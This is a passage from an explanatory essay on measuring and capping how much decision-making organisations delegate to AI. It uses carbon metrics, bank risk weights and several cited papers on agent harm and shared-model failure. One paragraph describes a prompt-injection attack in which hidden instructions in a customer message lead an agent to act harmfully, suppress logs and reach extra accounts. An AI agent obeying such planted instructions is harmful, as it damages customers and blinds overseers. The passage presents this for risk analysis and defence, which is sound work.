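The rate falls because methane has a lifetime in the air of only about 12 years. After 20 years, a tonne of methane has trapped roughly four-fifths of the heat it ever will. Much of a tonne of carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so the tonne traps nearly four times as much heat over 100 years as over 20.

Suppose a gas company leaks 1,000 tonnes of methane and a cement works emits 50,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The leak counts as 29,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide over 100 years, but as 82,500 tonnes over 20 years. The cement works is therefore the bigger polluter at the 100-year rate, and the gas company is the bigger polluter at the 20-year rate. Countries use the 100-year rate when they report under the Paris Agreement, but a government worried mainly about the next two decades could reasonably prefer the 20-year rate.

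So the index for greenhouse gases includes a value judgement too, but only about the period. Once countries agree on 100 years, scientists can calculate the rate for every gas from physics, with some uncertainty, and a country that emits a lot of methane can't ask for a different weight. This works because all the gases share a measurable effect. It also helps that a tonne of methane warms the planet by about the same amount whoever releases it.

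It is unclear whether different kinds of AI delegation have a shared effect, as greenhouse gases do in warming. Expected financial loss might serve as that effect within lending, but elsewhere it has the same gaps as the dollar values in the decision share.

The loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe is more like warming, since delegation in every sector could contribute to it. But, as with insurance rates, nobody can calculate how much a thousand automated loans contribute. The amount probably isn't fixed, either. If one lender among fifty hands its decisions to AI, applicants can go elsewhere and experienced loan officers still exist. When the last of the fifty does the same, applicants have no alternative and there are no experienced loan officers left, even though that lender may hand over no more decisions than the first did. A conversion rate per decision would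 have to depend on how much everyone else had already delegated.

Choosing the period to measure would also be difficult, because some harms appear much sooner than others. Like methane's warming, the harm from a wrongly removed post comes early, mostly within days. The loss of skilled staff builds up over years. In the earlier example of loan officers tested without AI, scores fell by three points a year, which is a small drop after one year but comes to 30 points after ten if the decline continues. An index of harm over the next twelve months would therefore give little weight to this loss, which worries Kulveit and colleagues most.

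### Thirty-two banks, one portfolio

Bank risk weights are partly empirical and partly conventional. They are estimates of real losses, but large banks may make many of them with their own models. In 2013 the Basel Committee published a test of how well those estimates agreed.

For the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013), 32 large international banks rated the same hypothetical portfolio of loans to governments, other banks and big companies. Because the borrowers were identical, the differences must have come mainly from the banks' models and from national rules. The committee then calculated how far those differences could move a bank's capital ratio from a benchmark of 10%, assuming each bank treated its other loans of these kinds as it had treated the hypothetical ones.

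For 22 of the 32 banks, the ratio stayed within one percentage point of the benchmark. For the most extreme banks, it could move by as much as two points in either direction. With capital of 10, a ratio of 12% means weighted assets of about 83, and a ratio of 8% means 125. One bank could therefore report weighted assets 50% higher than another with the same loans and capital.

The banks mostly agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but not on how risky they were. Their ratings varied least for companies and most for governments. The committee suggested that one reason was a lack of data, because borrowers like these rarely default. The banks disagreed especially about how much a bank would lose after a default.

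Risk weights may still be useful despite the results of the exercise. In a wider analysis of more than 100 banks, the Basel Committee attributed up to three-quarters of the variation in average credit-risk weights to real differences in what the banks held. Regulators want weights to vary for that reason.

The committee later limited how far a bank's models can reduce its capital requirements. Under the "output floor", agreed in 2017 and phased in over several years, a bank's total weighted assets can't be less than 72.5% of what they would be under the standard weights. Suppose the total is 100 under the standard weights and 60 under the bank's own models. The bank must use 72.5, so an 8% minimum requires capital of 5.8 instead of 4.8.

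A regulator should run the same kind of test on any proposed score for AI delegation before capping it. It could send the records of one invented hospital to thirty assessors and compare their results. If the assessors agreed only that the hospital had delegated less than the lender, the regulator could rank the two but would have no reliable level to cap. Data on AI delegation are likely to be even scarcer than the banks' data on governments. A floor would not help at first, because it needs a table of standard weights that regulators already trust more than the assessors' own.

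### A score of 45.8 out of 100

thinkwright's *AI Delegation Curve*, a small self-published index, already gives AI delegation a single score. In the second quarter of 2026 the score was 45.8 out of 100, up 8.1 points since 2025. The index covers nine fields: content moderation, algorithmic trading, software development, customer support, credit decisions, medical diagnosis, legal research, recruitment and education. It does not cover court rulings, welfare decisions or the armed forces.

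Another description of the project, thinkwright's *Delegation Curve*, explains that each field has three or four indicators, drawn from sources such as transparency reports, regulatory filings and surveys. A figure that is already a percentage can go in as it stands. A count needs a ceiling that stands for 100:

rescaled value = (value − baseline) ÷ (ceiling − baseline) × 100

Each field's score is a weighted average of its indicators, and the total is a weighted average of the nine field scores. The project publishes its data, formulas and weights, so anyone can change them and recalculate the result.

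The total score depends heavily on the ceiling chosen for each indicator. One indicator for medicine is the number of medical AI products cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. Suppose, as an invented example, that there are 1,000 such products and the baseline is zero. A ceiling of 2,000 gives a score of 50, and a ceiling of 4,000 gives 25. If each field had four equally weighted indicators and one indicator in every field fell by 25 points in this way, the total would drop by 6.25 points, from 45.8 to 39.6. thinkwright labels scores below 40 "nominal" and those from 40 to 74.9 "elevated", so a different choice of ceilings could change the label without any fall in delegation.

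The indicators also measure different things. thinkwright prefers direct evidence, such as the share of moderation decisions that software makes. It has plenty of direct evidence for moderation, but relies more on surveys and other indirect evidence for hiring, medicine, law and education. A survey finding that 60% of law firms used AI could enter the index as 60, and so could a report that software made 60% of a platform's removals. As with the surveys of businesses, the law firm figure wouldn't show how much work the firms had handed over.

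The project calls its score an estimate of "AI influence and delegated workflow share" and warns that it is not literally the share of human decisions that AI makes. But the short summary on the same page describes the index as tracking "what percentage of consequential decisions are delegated to AI", and the other description is similar. Readers who see only the number will probably also take it as that percentage.

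thinkwright compares its project to the Keeling Curve, the long record of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, which began before most people cared about the subject. Starting early is a good idea, and even a rough series can show a trend if the method stays the same. The Keeling Curve, though, records the concentration of one gas. It has no weights, and improving the instruments doesn't change what a part per million means. When the sources or scoring rules for the delegation index improve, thinkwright may restate earlier scores to match, while keeping the old ones available for audit. That is sensible for a research project. It would be awkward for a legal limit, because a revision could put a company in breach for a year in which it had complied.

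### Power in six dimensions

A more cautious design would first check whether the parts belong in one number. In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues propose a way to track how AI shifts power between groups such as technology companies, governments, universities and civil society, but they have not yet produced any scores.

They treat power as a relationship in which one actor gets another to do what it wants. For each pair of actors, they would record six things: the resources the first actor has, how it uses them, which of the second actor's actions it can affect, how much it changes the chance of each action, the costs to the first actor, and the costs to the second. For instance, a technology company might use its money and computing power to influence a university by funding some lines of research and not others. Four groups have 12 such relationships, since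 influence can run both ways between each pair, so the record would need at least 72 entries.

Kim and colleagues think it is futile to look for one absolute number for an actor's power over everybody else. The dimensions of power may not be comparable, since one actor may have more resources and another better means of using them. They don't rule out adding the figures up in some form, but they would publish a profile of each actor, a set of figures for each relationship and a written report on what the figures leave out.

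They also leave the choice of indicators to experts, recommending a version of the Delphi method. The experts answer questions anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own, until the answers stop changing. The answers are anonymous because a professor or an executive from a large company might otherwise intimidate people from a small charity. The method could produce weights that many people accept, though agreement among experts is weaker evidence than a measured effect such as warming.

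The AI Delegation Curve tracks how much AI does, while the AI Power Disparity Index would track which groups of people gain from it. The disparity index's definition of power covers only relations among human actors, so if a government and a technology company both let AI make more of their decisions, and neither gained influence over the other, the index might not change, even though people in both had less say than before.

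Kim and colleagues still want an index, because a visible figure can change what governments focus on. They point to the Human Development Index, a United Nations score that helped to broaden economic policy beyond income and growth. An index can do that even if nobody agrees that its weights are right, since nobody pays a fine for a low score. With a cap, the choice of weights could determine who is in breach. If the regulator capped each organisation's score at 40%, the platform would comply under equal weights, but the lender or the hospital would be in breach if half the weight moved to value or compute.

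## The argument that nothing can play the part of capital

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue that AI agents (AI systems that take actions as well as giving answers) have nothing that corresponds to a bank's capital. In their view, this makes it hard for regulators to agree on weights for a score, even with better data. The two work at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and the Federal Reserve Board, but the views in their preliminary paper are their own. Mehta took the opposite view with Effective Compute-at-Risk, a bank-style number for AI laboratories.

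### From expected loss to expected harm

Banks estimate the average loss on a loan by multiplying three numbers:

expected loss = probability of default × loss given default × exposure at default

Suppose a customer of the invented lender owes $20,000 and has a 2% chance of defaulting this year, in which case the lender would lose 40% of the debt. The expected loss is 2% × 40% × $20,000, or $160, which the lender can cover by charging more interest. Capital is meant to cover the much larger losses of a bad year. Under the Basel formula for banks that use their own models, the capital should be enough in 99.9% of cases.

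Nagaraj and Lee propose a counterpart for AI agents:

expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

Suppose the lender has an agent pay out approved loans. Each session has 12 steps, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a harmful action at each, so the probability for the session is 1 − 0.999¹², or 1.2%. If the agent took 24 steps before anyone looked, the probability would be 2.4%. (Nagaraj and Lee describe it as rising faster than the number of steps, but their formula makes it rise slightly more slowly.)

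Severity is the size of the harm minus the part staff can put right. If they notice 90% of wrong payments in time and recover 80% of those, they recover 72% overall. A wrong payment of $20,000 then has a severity of $5,600. The blast radius is how far the harm reaches, such as the number of accounts affected. With five accounts, the expected harm is about $335 a session.

### When all three factors rise together

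Multiplying three averages gives the right answer only if the factors vary independently. Nagaraj and Lee expect them to rise together, a pattern known in finance as wrong-way risk, because one attack can raise all three. An attacker who hides instructions in a customer's message makes a harmful action more likely. The attacker may also suppress the logs staff rely on to notice it, and may reach accounts the agent doesn't normally touch.

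| | Ordinary session (97%) | Session under attack (3%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a harmful action | 5% | 50% | 6.35% |
| Severity per account | $1,000 | $3,000 | $1,060 |
| Accounts reached | 1 | 3 | 1.06 |
| Expected harm | $50 | $4,500 | |

In this invented example, multiplying the averages gives $71, but the true average is 97% × $50 + 3% × $4,500, or about $184. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, whose numbers are also illustrative, multiplying the averages gives $838, while the true figure is $1,775. Attacks occurred in 3% of all the simulated sessions but in 98% of the worst 1%.

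*How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2025) describes how exposure and error can rise together more slowly, without an attacker. Firms start by giving AI simple tasks, come to trust it, and hand over harder ones until the work exceeds its abilities. AI would then be least reliable in a financial crisis, when decisions matter most, because each crisis differs from the past crises that the AI learned from.

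A single number is still possible. Banks face wrong-way risk too, and a model that accounts for correlation between the factors can produce an average in dollars.

### Why safeguards are not capital

Nagaraj and Lee argue that the harms from an agent, unlike bank losses, have no common unit. In one session an agent might send money to the wrong account, leak customers' records and break a compliance rule, and they see no defensible rate for converting a leaked record into dollars. They write that picking a rate anyway hides "a value judgement inside a constant".

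Capital also offsets losses dollar for dollar, whether they come from a mortgage or a fraud. An AI user's nearest equivalent is its safeguards, such as human review, the ability to reverse a payment, and limits on what the agent can reach. But spare review time can't reverse a payment, and each addition to a safeguard achieves less than the one before. In the simulation, an extra unit of review cut the loss in a bad session by $4,056 when there was hardly any review, and by $589 when there was plenty.

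Finally, a reserve can cover a loss of money, but it cannot make a leaked file private again or restore a database that an agent has destroyed. This point is less clear-cut than the other two, because money can compensate people for harm it cannot reverse. Courts award damages for deaths, and a company could keep a reserve to pay them. If an agent sends a customer's $20,000 to a thief, compensation is probably all the customer wants. But for the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, it is hard to say who would pay whom, or how people who had lost their influence could insist on being paid.

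### A set of acceptable safeguards

Nagaraj and Lee therefore replace the single capital figure with the set of all combinations of safeguards that would make the remaining harm acceptable. They take the idea from the mathematics of markets where exchanging one asset for another costs money. In such a market, no amount in one currency fully describes the reserve an investor needs, so *Set-valued risk measures for conical market models* (Hamel, Heyde and Rudloff, 2010) defines its risk measure as the set of all reserves that lead to an outcome a regulator would accept.

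A small example with two harms and two safeguards shows how this works. Suppose the lender's agent, without safeguards, would misdirect $800,000 and leak 8,000 customer records in a bad year. The regulator will accept at most $100,000 and 2,000 records. Each reviewer the lender hires halves the misdirected money but does nothing about leaks. Each restriction on the agent's access halves both. With *r* reviewers and *a* restrictions,

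money misdirected = $800,000 ÷ 2^(*r* + *a*)

records leaked = 8,000 ÷ 2^*a*

| | No restrictions | 1 restriction | 2 restrictions | 3 restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewers | Fails on both | Fails on both | Fails on money | **Acceptable** |
| 1 reviewer | Fails on both | Fails on both | **Acceptable** | **Acceptable** |
| 2 reviewers | Fails on both | Fails on leaks | **Acceptable** | **Acceptable** |
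| 3 reviewers | Fails on leaks | Fails on leaks | **Acceptable** | **Acceptable** |

The risk measure is the full set of acceptable combinations, including those with more safeguards than the table shows. Two combinations would become unacceptable if any safeguard were removed: one reviewer with two restrictions, and three restrictions with no reviewer. The lender can therefore replace the third restriction with a reviewer, but not the second, because with only one restriction even a hundred reviewers would leave 4,000 leaked records.

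A single score would not show this. If the regulator valued a leaked record at $10, the two limits would add up to $120,000. Four reviewers and one restriction would leave $25,000 misdirected and 4,000 records leaked, or $65,000 in total, so the lender would pass despite leaking twice as many records as permitted.

Choosing the limits of $100,000 and 2,000 records still requires value judgements, but each limit has its own unit, so nobody has to decide how many dollars a record is worth.

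### Harm that nobody can undo

Nagaraj and Lee prove a stronger result for irreversible harm. If such harm is large and frequent enough, reviewing and reversing actions can't bring it within an acceptable limit. The only safeguard that works then is to make the action impossible for the agent, for example by sending large irrevocable payments through a separate system.

Their test is the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions, known as expected shortfall. In the worst case they consider, about 0.594% of sessions include an irrevocable transfer of at least $50,000. If all of those fall within the worst 1%, the average there is at least

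$50,000 × 0.594% ÷ 1% = $29,700

The limit is $2,500. The simulated average is even higher, about $148,000, because many transfers are much larger than $50,000. In the cheapest acceptable solution, prevention removes 99% of this harm.

The proof assumes that review never stops an irrevocable action. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge this, and in an earlier simulation they assume that reviewers block 90% of the harmful actions they look at. If review stopped a share *q* of the transfers, the average would fall to (1 − *q*) × $148,000, so *q* would have to exceed 98% to meet the limit. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, people refused 14% of the dangerous ones and the automated check blocked 89%. The conclusion holds at both rates, but it depends on how well review works, which someone has to measure for each system.

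Review can also be hard to distinguish from prevention. In a hospital example, Nagaraj and Lee count compulsory human sign-off as prevention because the agent can't complete the action by itself, but a doctor who signs everything without reading it would prevent very little.

### A hundred firms on one model

Nagaraj and Lee's other main result concerns common exposure, which arises when many organisations depend on the same model or supplier. Suppose each of 100 firms has a 1% chance of a serious AI failure in any year. If their systems fail independently, one firm fails each year on average. If all of them use one model and fail only when it does, all 100 fail together in about one year in 100, and none fail in the other years.

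| | Independent systems | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures a year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a year with no failures | 37% | 99% |
| Chance of six or more failures | 0.05% | 1% |
| Average failures in the worst 1% of years | 4.4 | 100 |

Suppose the firms set up a joint fund that can pay for five failures a year. It would fall short about once in 1,900 years if the firms used independent systems, but once a century if they shared a model. When the shared model failed, the fund would cover a twentieth of the claims, and customers would have no working firm to switch to.

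Adding more firms helps only if they are independent. In the worst 1% of years, an average of 4.4% of firms fail if there are 100 independent firms, and about 1.3% fail if there are 10,000. If the firms share a model, the average is 100% however many there are.

Nagaraj and Lee prove a general version. Each agent has its own random harm, averaging *μ*, and a common shock with probability *p* adds harm *M* to every agent. As the number of agents grows, the average harm per agent in the worst share *s* of cases approaches

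*M* × *p* ÷ *s* + *μ*

provided that *p* is no larger than *s*. With their illustrative values (*M* = 1, *p* = 3%, *s* = 5%, *μ* = 0.15), this is 0.75, against an expected harm of 0.18. Without the common shock, it would fall to 0.15.

The theorem assumes that a shock strikes every agent at once, so it can't be used to estimate how likely such a shock is. That probability is the most important number and the hardest to estimate because, as Nagaraj and Lee concede, a fleet may have had one such shock in its entire history, or none.

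### How much different models share

Real systems fall somewhere between the two columns of the table. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how often AI agents make the same mistakes on the same questions. They convert the average correlation between the agents' errors, *ρ*, into an equivalent number of independent forecasters:

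*N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*)

Agents on the same model had a correlation of 0.68, so ten of them are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Using different models lowered the correlation to 0.40, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 2.2. The study used small open models and two-choice questions from a test built around common misconceptions, which may have raised the correlations. Lenders also assess different applicants, so a flaw in a shared model would affect all of them only if it showed up in many kinds of application.

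Buying models from different companies may not help much either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, though some of the answers may have been in the training data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which covers more than 350 models, found that the more accurate models had more highly correlated errors, even when they came from different providers.

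Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, had more success with a measure of how differently models produce their text. They picked groups of five models that differed most on this measure and let each group vote. These groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other groups of similar ability. A regulator who only counted suppliers would miss these differences between models.

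Common exposure can also arise within one firm. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes an investment system with 21 agents that each build a portfolio by a different method. If they all run on the same language model, the apparent variety may amount to "a single hidden bet". The agents' use of conventional optimisation software reduces this risk, because that software doesn't share the model's errors.

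Even agents on unrelated models could fail together if they copy one another. In another model, Nagaraj and Lee assume that agents pass on 10% of their peers' average harm in calm times and 60% under stress. Copying then raises an average harm of 0.15 to about 0.17 (0.15 ÷ 0.9) in calm times and 0.375 (0.15 ÷ 0.4) under stress, across the whole group at once. Nagaraj and Lee call the rise in copying under stress a conjecture. An experiment they cite found that language models followed their own information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for human professionals, but it did not test the models under stress.

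The 100 firms have the same total exposure whether or not they share a model, so a regulator would need a record of which firms depend on which model as well as the total. Bank regulators have the same problem, because banks that hold similar mortgages can fail together. This is a reason to distrust totals, but bank regulators still measure exposure in money.

### A cap without capital

One reply to Nagaraj and Lee is that a cap needs a unit of exposure but no stock that absorbs losses. Their own model of irreversible harm supports this. The part of the harm that comes from a shared fault is proportional to the fraction of agents exposed to it. With their illustrative values, the average harm per agent in the worst 5% of cases is

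0.01 + 0.294 × exposed fraction

so cutting the fraction from 100% to 50% reduces the harm from 0.304 to 0.157. A regulator could cap that fraction without requiring a reserve of any kind, and Nagaraj and Lee themselves recommend limiting shared dependence on any one model in advance.

They also accept a common unit within each kind of reversible harm. For each kind, they take the harm an agent could cause and subtract the harm its safeguards could contain, adjusting both for conditions. Suppose an agent could cause 1 unit of harm and its safeguards could contain 1.5. In ordinary times only part of the agent's power is active, and the result is

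0.3 × 1 − 1.0 × 1.5 = −1.2

which means the safeguards are more than sufficient. Under stress, more of the agent's power becomes active and the safeguards work less well:

2.2 × 1 − 0.4 × 1.5 = +1.6

This is close to a capital test, with safeguards in place of capital. A regulator could therefore cap misdirected money in dollars and leaks by the number of records. A single cap on both would still need a rate for converting one into the other. No cap would compensate the people harmed by the losses and leaks it allowed.

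### Conventions in banking

Another reply is that measuring bank risk in money is partly a matter of convention. Nagaraj and Lee's simulation illustrates this, though they draw a different lesson from it. Without safeguards, the loss that only 1% of sessions exceed is about $17,000, while the average loss in that worst 1% is about $166,000. Both are standard statistics in dollars, but enough review and reversibility can bring only the first within the $2,500 limit. The leverage ratio depends on conventions too. Danielsson and Uthemann warn that a firm could use AI to find types of borrowing, perhaps using derivatives, that are economically equivalent but that the ratio treats differently.

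An AI measure shouldn't be rejected just because someone had to choose a conversion rate. Loan losses eventually show that a bank's risk weight was wrong, and court settlements might show that $10 was the wrong price for a leaked record. But nothing similar would correct a price put on the loss of human influence.

Prices can also turn a set of acceptable options back into a single figure. *Measures of Systemic Risk* (Feinstein, Rudloff and Weber, 2015) defines the risk of a banking system as the set of all allocations of extra capital that would make the outcome acceptable. It then puts a price on each bank's capital and chooses the cheapest allocation. The lender could do the same with its safeguards. If a reviewer costs $60,000 a year and a restriction costs $100,000 in lost business, one reviewer and two restrictions cost $260,000, which is less than the $300,000 for three restrictions.

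The $260,000 is a single dollar figure that a regulator could compare across firms, but it measures the cost of making the agent acceptable, not the danger the agent poses without safeguards. If reviewers' wages halved, the figure would fall to $230,000 and that danger would be unchanged. Feinstein and colleagues also warn that the full set of allocations contains much more information than the one chosen from it.

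### What a rough unit can order

Even a rough unit might rank cases usefully. Nagaraj and Lee themselves would sort agents into tiers by autonomy, reversibility and blast radius. Even without an exact formula, an agent that makes irrevocable payments with little review clearly belongs in a higher tier than one that drafts internal memos.

We can compare some exposures without an exchange rate. Suppose a second lender's agent, without safeguards, would misdirect $400,000 and leak 4,000 records. Every combination of safeguards that is acceptable for the first lender is also acceptable for the second, so the second is less exposed whatever a record is worth.

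Suppose a third lender's agent would misdirect $1.6 million and leak 2,000 records. Four reviewers with no restrictions would be enough for the third lender but not the first, while one reviewer and two restrictions would be enough for the first but not the third. The third lender is more exposed if a record is worth less than about $133, and the first is more exposed if it is worth more. Which of the invented platform, lender and hospital is most exposed also depends on how the measures are weighted, since each ranks first on at least one. A rough unit, like a composite score, would be good enough for choosing which firms to inspect first, but not for capping the total.

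## Setting a cap and seeing whether it holds

A regulator who can't add up different kinds of AI delegation could still cap a single kind. Loan decisions are a reasonable place to start, because lenders already keep a record of every loan and one loan is much like another. Suppose the regulator rules that AI alone may make at most 50% of a lender's loan decisions. AI alone makes 70% of the invented lender's decisions, so the lender has to hand 40,000 decisions a year back to its officers. Whether it does so depends on how the regulator writes the rule.

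### Whom the cap covers and what they report

About 20% of EU enterprises used at least one AI technology in 2025, according to Eurostat figures in EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). A regulator could not manage a cap on every business that uses AI, so it would probably exempt small firms. If the exemption covered lenders that make fewer than 10,000 decisions a year, the invented lender could avoid the cap by splitting into 21 companies. To prevent this, the rule would have to treat companies with the same owner as one.

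There are reasons to cap the lender, whoever built its software, even though AI developers are far fewer and so look easier to regulate. A developer often can't see whether its customer has a person approve each decision, and a financial regulator may have no power over the developer. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) points out that the main companies developing AI are outside the reach of financial supervisors. The paper was written for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that watches for threats to the whole financial system. It traces its concern about AI to how people use it, which is another reason to cap the lender.

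A log with an entry for every loan would be more useful than a single yearly percentage from each lender, which would be easiest to report but which nobody could check. The log would show the application number, the amount, whether a person approved the decision, and how long that person had the file open. Certavixx Technologies argues for time-stamped records like these because a firm's policies and committee minutes can describe controls that don't operate in practice. It also says that firms use "human oversight" to mean three different things: approving an action beforehand, watching with the power to step in, and answering for the system as a whole. Only approval beforehand takes a decision out of the AI-alone count, so the regulator would have to define the term.

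Outside auditors could then compare a random sample of log entries with the loan files. Leading AI developers already face a broader demand from the White House, which has given them until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

### A limit on firms, sectors or the economy

A firm's managers can act to meet a limit on that firm. The lender's managers, for example, can hire officers and change the software's settings. If fifty lenders shared one limit and exceeded it, none would clearly be at fault, and each would prefer the others to cut back. The regulator would have to divide the total among them, giving each lender its own limit. A limit on the whole economy would have the same problem and would also need a common unit for loans, treatments and deleted posts.

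A sector-wide limit does give firms more freedom. If fifty equally large lenders had a joint limit of 50%, half of them could automate everything and the other half nothing. Applicants who wanted a person to decide could go to a lender that used no AI. With a limit on each firm, every lender would use some AI, but each would still employ people who could take some of the work back. For someone worried about reversibility, a limit on each firm seems better.

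### A ratio or a total

The 50% limit is a ratio, so it doesn't need to be reset every year as a lender grows. But the hypothetical lender could stay within the limit while the number of decisions made by AI alone rose from 100,000 to 200,000 as its business doubled.

Capping the total at 100,000 AI-alone decisions would prevent that growth. It would also favour established lenders, because a new competitor would need an allocation before it could use AI this way. The regulator would have to decide how much to give the new lender and whose allocation to cut.

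Firms would also try to get around the two limits in different ways. A lender can lower a ratio by recording more human decisions, but that wouldn't lower a total. To lower a total, it would gain more by recording several AI decisions as one, for example by having AI approve a customer's loan, credit card and overdraft together.

### Trading allowances

If the regulator sets a total, it could let firms buy and sell allowances, as many governments do with carbon emissions. Suppose the invented lender needs ten minutes of an officer's time to decide a loan, which costs $6.67 at $40 an hour. A second lender handles complicated business loans that take half an hour and cost $20 each. If each has to return 40,000 decisions to people, the total cost is about $1.07 million ($267,000 for the first and $800,000 for the second). If the second lender pays the first to return all 80,000, AI alone still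 makes the same number of decisions, but the total cost falls to $533,000.

Trading works for carbon dioxide because a tonne does the same harm wherever a factory emits it. The harm from AI-alone decisions varies too much for trading to work. If the invented hospital wanted AI to make its remaining 45,000 treatment decisions, it could buy 45,000 allowances from the platform. The platform would then return 45,000 of its 98 million removals to moderators, who would need 750 hours to decide them, at a cost of about $15,000. The total number of AI-alone decisions would stay the same, but the hospital's doctors would no longer make any treatment decisions.

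Restricting trades to a single kind of decision would prevent this. But trading would also reward the worst reviewers. An officer who approves a loan in 20 seconds costs the lender 22 cents, and if the regulator accepts the approval as a human decision, the lender can sell the spare allowance for up to $20. A regulator should make sure it can detect fake reviews before it allows trading.

### What happens on a breach

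A fine works only if cheating is likely to cost the lender more than complying. Returning 40,000 loans to officers for review costs the lender $267,000 a year. If it can fake the reviews for about $9,000, it saves about $258,000. With a one-in-four chance of being caught each year, the fine would have to exceed about $1.03 million to make cheating more expensive than complying.

The regulator could also make the lender stop using AI for some decisions. Bodkin and colleagues attach similar consequences to their comprehension audits of AI research. In addition to the pause after a single failed audit, a unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything, and the company has to roll back affected releases. The team can appeal. If the lender's officers failed to explain a sample of its car loan decisions, AI might no longer be allowed to decide car loans alone.

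Switching off all the lender's AI at once would be too harsh. The lender's officers decide 60,000 loans a year, so most of its 200,000 applicants would have to wait or go elsewhere. Bank rules avoid this problem by restricting dividends before a bank's capital falls to the minimum. An AI regulator could similarly bar new uses of AI at 45%, require a hiring plan at 50%, and suspend particular uses only if the lender ignored the plan.

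### How high to set the limit

Nothing so far explains why the limit should be 50%. Bodkin and colleagues ask a similar question about the metrics Chan and colleagues proposed for AI companies: "what value of metrics indicates excessive risk?" Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how far they have automated their own research, but neither has proposed a level at which those figures would trigger limits.

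Whether a company meets a cap can depend on how the cap defines delegation. In August 2026, Anthropic put the share of its research and development work that Claude "leads" at 26%, meaning Claude does most of the task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result. It put the share in which AI at least "collaborates" above 90%. Anthropic would therefore be well under a 50% cap that counted only work Claude leads, but far over one that counted all work in which AI at least collaborates.

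Many researchers doubt that anyone could find the right number. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers, 14 of whom ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. Respondents were sceptical about defining effective red lines for it. One said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk itself. Bodkin and colleagues avoid choosing a percentage by testing whether the responsible people understand the work. Auditors would still need to set a passing grade, but they can examine people's understanding directly.

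For the lender, a regulator could derive a limit from how much work people could take back in an emergency. Suppose its officers could handle 25% more loans than usual for a few months by working overtime. If the AI failed, the share of normal lending they could keep up would be

(1 − AI-alone share) × 1.25

A lender that delegates 70% of its work to AI could keep up 37.5% of its business without it, while one that delegates 50% could keep up 62.5%. A regulator who wanted lenders to keep up at least 60% would set the cap at 52%. The 60% is still a judgment, but the public can understand what it means, and the regulator can test a lender by making it work without AI for a week. A hospital would need a different limit, because stopping even a tenth of treatments might be unacceptable.

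### Three ways to reach 50%

The lender could comply by having its officers decide 40,000 more loans. It could also reach 50% without changing much.

It could have staff click "approve" on 40,000 of the AI's decisions, spending 20 seconds on each. This takes 222 hours a year, about an eighth of one employee's time. Or it could record more steps for each loan that its officers decide. If 60,000 human decisions become 140,000 recorded steps, such as checking a payslip and then approving the loan, the share is

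140,000 ÷ (140,000 + 140,000) = 50%

The lender could also outsource decisions. If another company's AI decides 80,000 of the loans and the lender leaves these out of its report, the report will show that AI alone decided 60,000 of 120,000 loans, which is also 50%.

| | Before the cap | Honest compliance | Clicking | Splitting | Outsourcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-alone decisions reported | 140,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 140,000 | 60,000 |
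| Human decisions reported | 60,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 140,000 | 60,000 |
| AI-alone share | 70% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Share weighted by value | 70% | 50% | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Reported decisions per loan | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Minutes per human decision | 10 | 10 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 10 |
| Officers' hours on decisions | 10,000 | 16,667 | 10,222 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Clicking shows up in the review times, but a regulator could easily miss it. The median stays at ten minutes because 60% of the human decisions are still careful. The average falls to 6.1 minutes, which the lender might explain as greater efficiency. The full distribution is harder to explain because it has one cluster at ten minutes, another at 20 seconds and nothing in between.

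The lender could hide this by telling staff to leave each file open for ten minutes. The log would then record 16,667 hours of human decisions, but the payroll would cover only about 10,200 paid officer hours. Staff might also appear to be reviewing several files at once.

Planted errors would be a more direct test. Suppose the regulator adds 100 flawed applications to those that people are supposed to decide. If officers catch 60% of flaws in a ten-minute review, an honest lender catches 60. At the cheating lender, officers review 60 of the flawed applications and catch 36. Staff click through the other 40 and, if they catch only 5%, find 2, for a total of 38. A poor result could also mean that the officers are bad at their jobs, but the regulator would want to know that too.

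Splitting doesn't change the review minutes per loan, and planted errors wouldn't reveal it because the officers do examine their 60,000 loans. The regulator would notice that 200,000 loans have produced 280,000 decisions, and that loans decided by people have 2.3 recorded steps each while those decided by AI have one. Weighting by value exposes the splitting immediately, because the AI still decides $2.8 billion of the $4 billion. Counting each application once, however many steps it has, would work just as well.

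Neither weighting nor planted errors would reveal outsourcing, since the missing loans aren't in the report. The regulator would have to compare the number of reported decisions with the number of applications the lender received. A better rule would assign every decision to the firm that puts up the money, even if it paid somebody else to decide. Banks similarly hid leverage in off-balance-sheet vehicles before 2008, as Mendonca and Baily (2026) recall in *Lenny Mendonca & Martin Neil Baily see looming worker displacement*.

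In all three cases, officers' hours differ from what they would be under honest compliance, so payroll records are probably the best single check. But hours shouldn't become the target. A lender whose officers learned to judge loans in eight minutes would need fewer hours without doing anything wrong, and a lender that paid people to sit in front of open files would meet the target.

### Moving abroad

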